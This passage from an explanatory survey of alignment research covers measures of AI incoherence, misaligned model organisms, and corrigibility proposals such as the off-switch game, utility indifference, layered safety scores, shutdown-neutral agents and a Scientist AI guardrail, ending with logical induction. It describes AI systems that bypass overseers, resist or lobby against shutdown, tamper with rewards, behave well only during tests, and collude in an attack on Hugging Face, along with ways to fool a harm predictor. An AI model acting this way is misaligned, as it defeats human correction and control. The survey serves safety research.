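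The critique tests this prediction with a hypothetical model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model's error-incoherence is almost 1, but according to the critique, that is no reason to be confident that it won't pursue goals against human interests. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be much better than if the two values were reversed, because any unintended goal would vary between runs and over time.

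A competent planner with a fixed wrong goal usually has no reason to behave differently each time, so scattered failures are some evidence against such a goal. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, because a good player has to be unpredictable. The evidence also covers only failures that appear in tests, and a system that behaves well until the tests are over has none. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive system would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want, but in this case the bias would appear only after the tests.

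The researchers also offered a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that optimise a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible systems that change over time, so developers shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. According to the critique, the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces those. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said that it was his point, since nearly every useful property takes work. This exchange doesn't settle whether training will make systems better at pursuing goals before it gives them the right ones.

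*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that even the revised measure combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes. A developer who knows only that a model's errors are mostly variance still has to find out why they vary.

### Contradictions between answers

Graham and colleagues, by contrast, didn't compare answers with a correct one. They note that a perfectly coherent model can give varied answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference among the options. As an example of ambiguity, they cite an experiment in which models resisted shutdown while working on a task. Most of the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

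The researchers therefore wrote 175 short, unambiguous questions with either high stakes or an obvious answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours. Another asks what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. Models could answer in their own words, so a model that consistently refused to answer, or consistently said it had no preference, counted as coherent.

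Each model answered each question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the 20 answers into groups, so that answers ended up in different groups only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. The score is the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If one answer contradicts the other 19, H is about 0.20, and if the answers split evenly between two positions, it is 0.69. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

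The 16 frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 0.06 nats. For example, a model would get this score if it gave one contradictory answer out of 20 on 30% of the questions and none on the rest. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

These results depend on the judge, so the researchers tested it on 87 sets of artificial answers with known groupings. It sorted them all correctly. A much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with it 92% of the time about whether a set contained one position or several.

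The low scores don't show that frontier models are coherent in general, and Graham and colleagues don't claim that they do. Developers train models to give particular answers to many questions like these, which may favour their finished products. Twenty answers can also miss rare behaviour. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, so the test provides little evidence about the long attempts in which Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter. The test also doesn't check for circular preferences across different questions.

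### Models trained to misbehave

The results were very different for model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it. Graham and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on a narrow set of examples. One had learned to write insecure code without warning the user. Earlier research found that this training also makes models give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

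The insecure-code model scored 0.89 nats, equivalent to giving about 2.4 equally common positions on each question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. When asked whether it had goals its developers didn't intend, it said in one answer that it sought maximum power and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place.

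Another model had learned individually harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Previous work described it as adopting Hitler's persona because it gave his name when asked about itself. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" It seems to have learned to bring up Hitler in many contexts rather than to consistently believe that it is him.

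The training might have damaged the models' general abilities, which would explain part of this. On a test of school mathematics, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% for the insecure-code model and to 74% for a model trained to exploit its scoring rules. These were also the two least consistent models. But the Hitler model scored 95% and was still much less consistent than the original.

The researchers tried several ways to make the models more consistent. Adding written-out reasoning to the training examples reduced the entropy of three models by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, but they remained less consistent than frontier models. In two models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, a friendlier tone had no clear effect. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored the original consistency, though the researchers ran only a few trials. Such a mixture would be useful for making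 model organisms only if the model kept the fault researchers want to study.

Researchers usually report how often a model organism gives misaligned answers. A rate of eight in 20 could come from a model with one harmful aim that it sometimes conceals, or from a model that switches between incompatible characters. Graham and colleagues conclude that many common model organisms are broken and may be poor evidence about an AI that is coherently misaligned. For example, a training method might correct one of them only because the model already answers correctly much of the time.

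The models are still useful. A company could accidentally produce a similar model by training on a narrow dataset, and whichever character happened to answer could harm the company's customers. To understand that risk, researchers need to study the inconsistency too.

Separate runs can also go wrong in the same direction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined the same attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Measurements that treat each run as independent would miss this kind of failure, because the agents influenced one another.

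## Shutdown and deference when the system misjudges

People can limit the damage from both systematic and random failures if they can switch a system off in time. A planner often has a reason to prevent this, because it achieves less once it is off. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove or outweigh that reason, many with a proof. Most of the proofs assume the system is right about something, such as what people want, how reliable they are, or how likely an action is to do harm. A system that reasons heuristically will sometimes be wrong about these.

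### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, propose making a robot uncertain about what its user wants. The robot is considering an action and doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human, but the human does. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
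- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A perfect overseer allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by deferring even though the action is probably good.

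Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that deferring is never worse than the robot's other options if the human always decides correctly. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the robot has to treat the human's decision as information about the action. If it regarded shutdown as a random event, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

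Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, which is still better than acting. The table also shows what the robot calculates if it wrongly assigns +10 a probability of 0.95.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Overseer's error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot's choice |
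|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 2 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 10% | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0% | 9 | 9.5 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 10% | 9 | 8.5 | Act |

In the last row, the robot bypasses the overseer because it estimates that it will get 9 on average by doing so and 8.5 by deferring. The true odds haven't changed, so it gets 2 on average when it would have gotten 5 by deferring.

If p is the robot's probability that the action is good and e is the overseer's error rate, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). The robot therefore defers when e is less than 1 − p, meaning it thinks the overseer is less likely to make a mistake than the action is to be bad. It can misjudge either number. A robot with the correct value of p, 0.6, would also bypass the overseer if it wrongly thought the overseer erred half the time.

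Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar condition for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the human allows an action of a given value, π′ is how fast that probability rises with the value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions track the action's value. The second is the expected cost of being overruled by someone whose decisions had nothing to do with the action's value. As the robot becomes more certain, the first term shrinks, and the possibility of human error eventually makes Δ negative.

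A system is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But an overconfident robot may treat a competent adult the same way.

Developers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which actions to propose. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and excess uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that learns human preferences with a machine learning model, and concludes that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The last row of the table shows that uncertainty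 isn't sufficient, since the robot there still gives the action a 5% chance of being bad.

### Overseers with different kinds of error

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extend the game to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. They note that people may choose wrongly because their preferences are inconsistent, or because they can't process data fast enough, as in stock trades that take milliseconds. They model a person who errs 10% of the time as someone who pursues their own interests with probability 0.9 and the exact opposite with probability 0.1. This lets them apply ordinary game theory, which assumes rational players.

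The value of deferring then depends on how often the human allows good actions and how often they allow bad ones:

Value of deferring = P(good) × P(allowed if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allowed if bad) × average loss

This is the formula in their proof. The theorem itself has the probability of a correct decision in the second term, apparently a misprint.

Overconfidence gives a robot the most reason to avoid overseers who would block actions it thinks are good. The strict overseer above blocks 10% of good actions and allows 10% of bad ones. A more lenient overseer might allow every good action but also a quarter of the bad ones. At the true odds, both make a mistake in 10% of cases, and deferring to either is worth 5. But a robot that believes the action is 95% likely to be good values deferring to the strict overseer at 8.5 and to the lenient one at 9.375. It values acting without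 asking at 9, so it bypasses the strict overseer and consults the lenient one.

### When the robot has the wrong model of human values

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot's picture of human values is right apart from some unknown quantity that the human can help it learn. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when a programming mistake makes the picture itself wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a robot learns what a human values while trying to help.)

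In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows which value θ has, but the robot considers the two equally likely. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, so it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot is as uncertain about θ as the correct one, and the human can still tell it something about θ. But the risky action looks better to it than the safe one for both possible values of θ, so nothing the human says changes its choice. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5. The human's advice can't make up for this, because the most anyone can gain is 2. A shutdown button doesn't help either, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

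Carey then makes the robot obey shutdown orders automatically. The human can now tell it to take the safe action, and order a shutdown if it starts on the risky one. This strategy is worth 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the button works, the faulty version does so, because it expects to gain from staying on. Adding a large reward for shutting down makes even a correct robot shut down, so it does no useful work.

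Carey argues that the earlier theorems would require a robot to be uncertain about everything that might matter. In practice, developers will have to approximate this with many heuristics, none of which can contain a relevant mistake. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove the module.

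A check that relies on the faulty model can fail along with it. One earlier proposal has a robot obey orders for a trial period and then act independently only if its model predicted the orders accurately. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the human repeatedly orders the good action, the robot scores its predictions as perfect. After the trial, it performs the bad action every time.

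### Always asking

A robot could instead follow a fixed rule of proposing every action and waiting for approval. In the table above, this rule earns 5 with the overseer who errs 10% of the time, whatever the robot believes about the action. It therefore protects against the overconfidence that undermines deference in the off-switch game.

The rule is a heuristic, though, and can do badly in unfamiliar cases. If the overseer doesn't understand the situation and decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting. The calculation also leaves out any harm caused by waiting. For example, a delivery robot that stops on a level crossing to ask for directions may be in more danger than one that guesses and keeps moving.

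The robot also has to recognise when the rule applies. A software agent that asks before deleting a file might overwrite one without asking, because nobody listed overwriting as an action that needs approval. A capable planner may also look for ways around the rule, as Carey's robot does with the button. A fixed rule is safer when the system gains nothing by avoiding it.

### Utility indifference

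Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, is meant to leave a system with no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. When someone shuts the system down, it receives as much reward as it would have expected from carrying on.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses it 2 points after that. Each electric car always earns 1 point. If the agent does nothing to influence them, the people press the button after six time steps. But whenever lobbying has any effect, the agent builds nine cars in a step instead of ten and uses the spare capacity to lobby for a delay.

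In a simulation where the agent has moderate lobbying power, it stops lobbying if electric cars earn exactly 2 points after the button press. At 1.5 points, the agent lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. Holtman credits Armstrong with the idea that the agent can calculate the right compensation itself when someone presses the button, so designers don't have to get it right in advance.

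Holtman uses this idea in a safety layer for utility maximisers. He reports a proof that, in a large set of non-hostile environments, the layer meets the five requirements for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The agent must shut down when told to, not prevent the shutdown order, not cause it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its job. However, Holtman's simulated agent predicts the future perfectly. He also notes that in his later analysis, an agent meets all the requirements but is still less corrigible than people would want.

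An agent can be indifferent to shutdown even when it is wrong about the world. If it overestimates the factory's future earnings, it will overestimate its compensation by the same amount. But the two estimates have to match, and a heuristic reasoner can get different answers to the same question by different routes. If its planning rule puts the value of continuing at 100 and its compensation rule puts it at 97, the agent has a 3-point incentive to prevent the button press. If the figures are reversed, it has an incentive to cause the press.

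Even without such a mismatch, a small outside advantage can lead the robot to avoid the shutdown button. In one version of Carey's game, the compensation equals the value the robot would expect once it has reached the place where the button works. The robot goes there and accepts shutdown if staying away would leave it slightly worse off, but it stays away if it can gain a little by doing so, perhaps by using the button's parts for something else.

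Carey also considers keeping the robot exactly indifferent between shutdown and its best alternative at every moment. The robot would then have no basis for choosing between them. If it left all such ties to the human, it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

### Putting safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that a single reward can't reliably combine a task with obedience. His impossibility result covers environments with three features:

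- Shutting down earns nothing from then on.
- The system can tamper with its reward so that it always receives more than twice the highest genuine reward.
- The reward is positive in some situations that humans consider catastrophic.

If a system maximises its total reward, no single reward function makes it satisfy all five corrigibility requirements across these environments. The system resists shutdown when continuing would earn more reward, tampers with its reward when it can, and in some environments passes through a catastrophe to reach a larger reward. The result assumes the system values rewards received after tampering as much as genuine ones.

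Nayebi instead gives the system five separate scores, in order of importance:

1. **Deference.** It gets +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses points for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses points for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals.
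5. **The task.** It gets a score between −B and B for ordinary usefulness.

The system maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart that a gain on a lower-priority score can't compensate for a violation of a higher-priority one. For example, if B is 1 and the low-impact penalty is always 0 or 1, weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. If we rescale the off-switch example so that the action is worth +1 or −1, the overconfident robot estimates that acting at once has an advantage of only 0.05. It waits because acting would reduce its weighted deference score by 16 points.

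The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of how good its action is. But the best policy in the one-step version is to always wait for approval, and that policy has the same weaknesses as the fixed rule. Nayebi shows that a perfectly corrigible system can do harm if its human overseer approves everything. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the overseer shuts the system down whenever they expect its action to be worse than stopping.

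He also proves a bound for systems that are only approximately right. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total score, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the planner falls short of the best possible plan. The probability that the system acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where the Δs are safety margins calculated from the weights. In the example, the margins are 3, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 8%. If both are 0.1, the bound is 83%, even though the total score can vary by as much as 34 points.

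Nayebi's abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible situation, which is a much stronger condition. A learned score could be accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare situation, and a planner searching for high scores might find that situation.

The guarantee is weaker over several steps. In a system that discounts the future, a reward one step later is worth γ times as much as the same reward now. The proof requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible total score, so that no later gain can justify a violation now. Nayebi suggests that suitable weights exist for γ up to one third at best, and that developers can otherwise limit the rewards. But his weight conditions make the largest total score more than 4.5 times α₄, while the third margin is less than α₄. Unless developers limit the rewards,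 γ must therefore be below 0.1. Reinforcement learning often uses values close to 1, such as 0.99.

The bound also grows quickly with the number of steps. Even at γ = 0.1, three steps multiply it by 1 + 10 + 100 = 111. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a system built this way to avoid failure on a long task, though it doesn't show that the system would fail.

### Having no preference about when to stop

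In Thornley's design, the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. For example, a warehouse robot might prefer delivering six parcels in an hour to delivering five in an hour, but have no preference between either of these and delivering nine in two hours. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, but incomplete preferences needn't leave an agent open to exploitation.

Because this is a preferential gap and not indifference, adding a tenth parcel to the longer run wouldn't make the robot prefer that run. In principle, this solves the problem in Carey's game, where even a tiny gain from avoiding the button makes the robot avoid it.

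*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues use deep reinforcement learning to train agents to behave this way in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. The agents collect coins and can step on a button that makes the game last longer. Their reward depends on how many coins they collect compared with the most they could have collected in a game of that length, so a short game can be worth as much as a long one. The reward falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length.

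To see why this encourages variety, suppose a perfect game is worth 1 point and each repeat of a length is worth 10% less than the previous game of that length. An agent that chooses the long game four times gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439 points. One that alternates between long and short gets 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8.

Cullen and colleagues score agents on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness measures how well an agent collects coins for the length it chooses, and neutrality is highest when it chooses every available length equally often. They conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

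A neutral agent isn't necessarily obedient, and will sometimes press a button that delays shutdown if doing so takes no effort. The design helps mainly when resisting shutdown takes effort that the agent could have spent on its task, because the agent then has a reason not to resist. Misjudgements may also do less harm than in the off-switch game. A neutral agent that overestimates the value of its work has no extra reason to delay shutdown, although it might do so by accident if it doesn't realise that an action will have that effect.

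The main assumption is that training instils this pattern of preferences and that the pattern carries over to new situations. A gridworld has an obvious button and only a few possible episode lengths. In a more open-ended task, an agent might learn to be neutral about the button but not about copying itself to another server. Developers would also find the pattern hard to check in a language model, because a forced choice between two options can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

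### A predictor without goals

Another approach is to have a separate system with no goals of its own check an agent's planned actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely each action is to cause harm and block it if that probability is above a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument for Scientist AI's central component, the predictor.

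The predictor is trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from given starting beliefs and a fixed body of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor can learn from human writing without having to imitate it. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions, which is meant to give it no reason to steer events by answering dishonestly.

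Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real predictor will never represent a fully consistent set of probabilities, so they add a margin for error. If the predictor's estimate is within δ of the ideal probability, a guardrail can subtract δ from its threshold. For example, if it should block any action with at least a 1% chance of harm and δ is 0.4 percentage points, it allows only actions with an estimate below 0.6%. If δ is 2 points, it has to block every action, because the ideal probability of harm could be as high as 2% even when the estimate is zero.

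More computation should reduce δ, but nobody can calculate the ideal probabilities for most practical questions, so developers must estimate δ too. The margin also holds only with high probability, so it may fail for some questions. An agent whose plans keep being rejected might find a way to describe them that makes the predictor underestimate their risk. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such adversarial questions.

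Earlier work had similar limits. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) considers a set of theories that each predict the probability of harm. If the true theory is in the set, the highest prediction is at least as high as the true probability. But the bounds that can be estimated from data hold only with some probability, and tightening them generally makes them less certain. Estimating them also requires enough computing power to approximate the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the probability of harm given an event with zero probability is undefined, so the guardrail may have to reject questions about very unlikely events.

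The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns whether training might accidentally produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that lets through too much harm even with the guardrail in place. It groups predictors by how far they are from the ideal and shows that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes them at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most 0.1%.

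The bound depends on whether the predictor's errors are coordinated. It doesn't require the predictor to be close to the ideal, so approximation error alone doesn't invalidate it. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that need many coordinated underestimates or very large ones, and argue that such patterns of error are rare and that training doesn't directly favour them. They haven't measured C or R for a real system.

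Heuristics could make this assumption less safe. One bad rule, such as ignoring any harm spread thinly over many people, would produce thousands of underestimates even if the predictor had no goal. The theorem covers this case only if predictors with such rules are rare and training doesn't make them much more common. It isn't obvious that these conditions hold, since a simple rule that is usually right may be easy to learn.

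Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Their guarantee is relative to the ideal posterior, which can be wrong about the world. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is toxic, even a system that matches the posterior perfectly could approve its release.

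## Formal standards for reasoning with limited computation

The guardrail proposed for Scientist AI needs a margin for error because its standard is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which no computer can run. A standard that a limited reasoner can meet would be more useful. It can't require full consistency, but it must rule out some sets of guesses.

### Beliefs that withstand betting

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) judges a reasoner by whether others can keep making money from its beliefs. Every day, the reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, so the price works like a probability. A theorem prover also publishes more results each day. It eventually proves everything that follows from the axioms, but any particular sentence may take a very long time.

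Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that decides what to order each day from the prices so far, and its running time can grow only as a polynomial in the number of days. Its net worth depends on how its open bets turn out, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider every possibility that the published results haven't ruled out. Let Vₙ(w) be the trader's net worth on day n in possibility w. The trader exploits the reasoner if:

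- there is a limit L such that Vₙ(w) ≥ −L for every day n and every w still open on that day, and
- there is no limit U such that Vₙ(w) ≤ U for all of them.

The trader risks only a fixed amount, but its possible winnings grow without limit. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the reasoner prices a series of sentences like "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.04 each, and the digits are so far out that nobody can calculate them in time to bet. A trader starts with 1 unit of money. It stakes 5% of what it has on one sentence, waits for the proof, and then bets on the next. A win multiplies its money by 1 + 0.05 × 24 = 2.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.95. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, as in a random sequence, the average growth per bet is

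0.1 × ln 2.2 + 0.9 × ln 0.95 ≈ 0.033

or about 3%. The trader can never lose more than its initial unit, and in the long run its money grows without limit. A reasoner that kept the price at 0.04 would therefore fail. It has to move towards 0.1, unless the digits have a pattern that a fast program could find.

The limit on the traders' running time makes the criterion achievable. A trader with unlimited computation could compute every digit and exploit any reasoner that had not also computed them all.

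Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the criterion can be met by constructing a reasoner that meets it. Their algorithm works through a list of all the efficient traders, adding one each day. It gives each trader a limited budget and a small weight, so that the traders' combined losses can't exceed a fixed amount. It then looks for prices at which their combined orders for day n can gain at most 1/2ⁿ, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided that each order changes continuously with the prices. Over all the days, the combined gain is at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Since the other traders' losses are limited, no single trader can win without limit.

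### What holds in the limit

The criterion implies, among other things, that the price of every sentence converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The limit is 1 for provable sentences, 0 for disprovable ones, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms leave undecided.

The reasoner can also become confident in theorems before the theorem prover proves them. Suppose a fast program writes down one theorem a day, and the proofs get longer so quickly that the prover falls further and further behind. As the days go on, the price of each new theorem on the day it appears still approaches 1. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying the underpriced theorems and waiting for the proofs.

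The criterion even handles sentences about the reasoner's own prices, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 0.5". That sentence would be true and worth buying at a price below 0.5, but false and worth selling at a higher price, so the reasoner's prices for such sentences approach 0.5.

But these guarantees concern the long run. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers, the reasoner would still meet the criterion, because traders can win only a limited amount in a million days. So meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee that a price of 0.9 on a particular day is a good estimate. There is also no general formula for how long the prices take to settle, because a computer could use one to separate all provable sentences from all disprovable ones, which logicians have shown to be impossible.

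This is a serious limitation for safety because a reasoner could underestimate the danger of three actions that each cause a disaster and still satisfy the criterion if its later beliefs are excellent. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

### From beliefs to decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. An agent faces a long series of decisions, and each choice earns a reward between 0 and 1. Before each choice, the agent states how much reward it expects. It draws on many efficient programs, called hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a specific reward for choosing it.

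The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two requirements. Its stated expectations must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and may reject it only if its record gets worse without limit. If M is the set of tests, rₜ the reward at time t and hₜ the promise, the record is

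R = Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summed over the tests in M

and it must fall towards −∞.

For example, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some remote digit of π is even. One hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.9. Its tests earn 0.5 on average, so its record falls by about 0.4 per test and the agent can reject it. Another hypothesis recommends the certain reward and promises 0.6. The reward always matches that promise, so the agent can't go on expecting less than 0.6. The agent's expectations also can't exceed its rewards on average, so it must eventually earn about 0.6 or more per decision. It can do this without working out the digits or holding consistent beliefs about them.

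Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction in which hypotheses bid for the right to make each decision. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that bid more than they earn run out of money, but small allowances let them try again occasionally. The agent needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses it tests. The theory also covers games between agents that predict each other, where assuming that each agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs can lead to contradictions.

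The criterion works for repeated bets on digits, but its testing requirement is a problem when mistakes are irreversible. If a hypothesis predicts a high reward for deleting a company's backups, the agent has to delete them before it can count a bad result as evidence against the hypothesis.

### Guessing until an argument says otherwise

Logical induction is also slow to respond to a good argument. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), such methods would eventually learn to trust a type of argument by seeing it predict well, but they wouldn't automatically recognise that a new argument is convincing. Christiano and his co-authors, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, wanted a standard for this ability.

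One approach starts from how mathematicians guess whether unproved statements are true. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A number chosen at random up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, so there should be infinitely many.

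Independence is only a default assumption, which Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. Without any information about how two things are related, we multiply their probabilities, and we revise the result if an argument reveals a link. Multiplying probabilities would also predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only example. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

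For example, suppose A and B are bits, each equal to 1 half the time, with definitions too complicated to analyse. The probability that both are 1 is the expected value of AB, and the default estimate is ½ × ½ = ¼. Now someone shows that B is always the opposite of A, so B = 1 − A. Then

AB = A(1 − A) = A − A² = 0

because A² = A when A is 0 or 1, and the estimate should fall to 0. If the argument had instead shown that the bits agree 80% of the time, the estimate should rise to 0.4.

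A heuristic estimator would make such revisions automatically. It takes a quantity X and a set of arguments Π, and always returns a best guess, G(X | Π). A proof checker, by contrast, takes a statement and a supposed proof, and reports whether the statement is true, false, or not settled by the proof. The estimator's arguments don't have to be proofs, and it has to combine all of them, because a later argument can undermine an earlier one.

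Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants.** If c is a fixed number, G(c | Π) = c.
- **Linearity.** For fixed numbers a and b, G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π).
- **Respect for proofs.** A proof that X ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator sees.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument that has nothing to do with X doesn't change the estimate of X.
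- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence.** If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are still informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason" precisely. But the list already excludes some simple methods, such as taking the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. If nobody can prove anything about A and B, this method gives ½ for each of the four combinations of their values, such as "both are 1". The four estimates add up to 2, but exactly one combination must be true, so they would add up to 1 if the method were linear.

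Assuming independence everywhere isn't enough either. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit that computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). Each half is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying gives 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because both halves contain x₂. An estimator can do better by tracking such dependencies, but Christiano and colleagues' best general method sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

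### Errors that the estimator can't predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) add another requirement in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They argue that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, it reaches the true sum, 78. The estimate fell by 12 overall, but there was no reason at the start to expect a fall.

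The paper calls this property iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

so the estimator's guess about its own better-informed estimate equals its current estimate. A related property, error orthogonality, forbids errors that go together with the estimator's other estimates. Suppose a delivery planner underestimates journey times whenever it estimates that traffic is heavy. It could improve its times by adding a few minutes in heavy traffic, so its errors are predictable from something it already knows.

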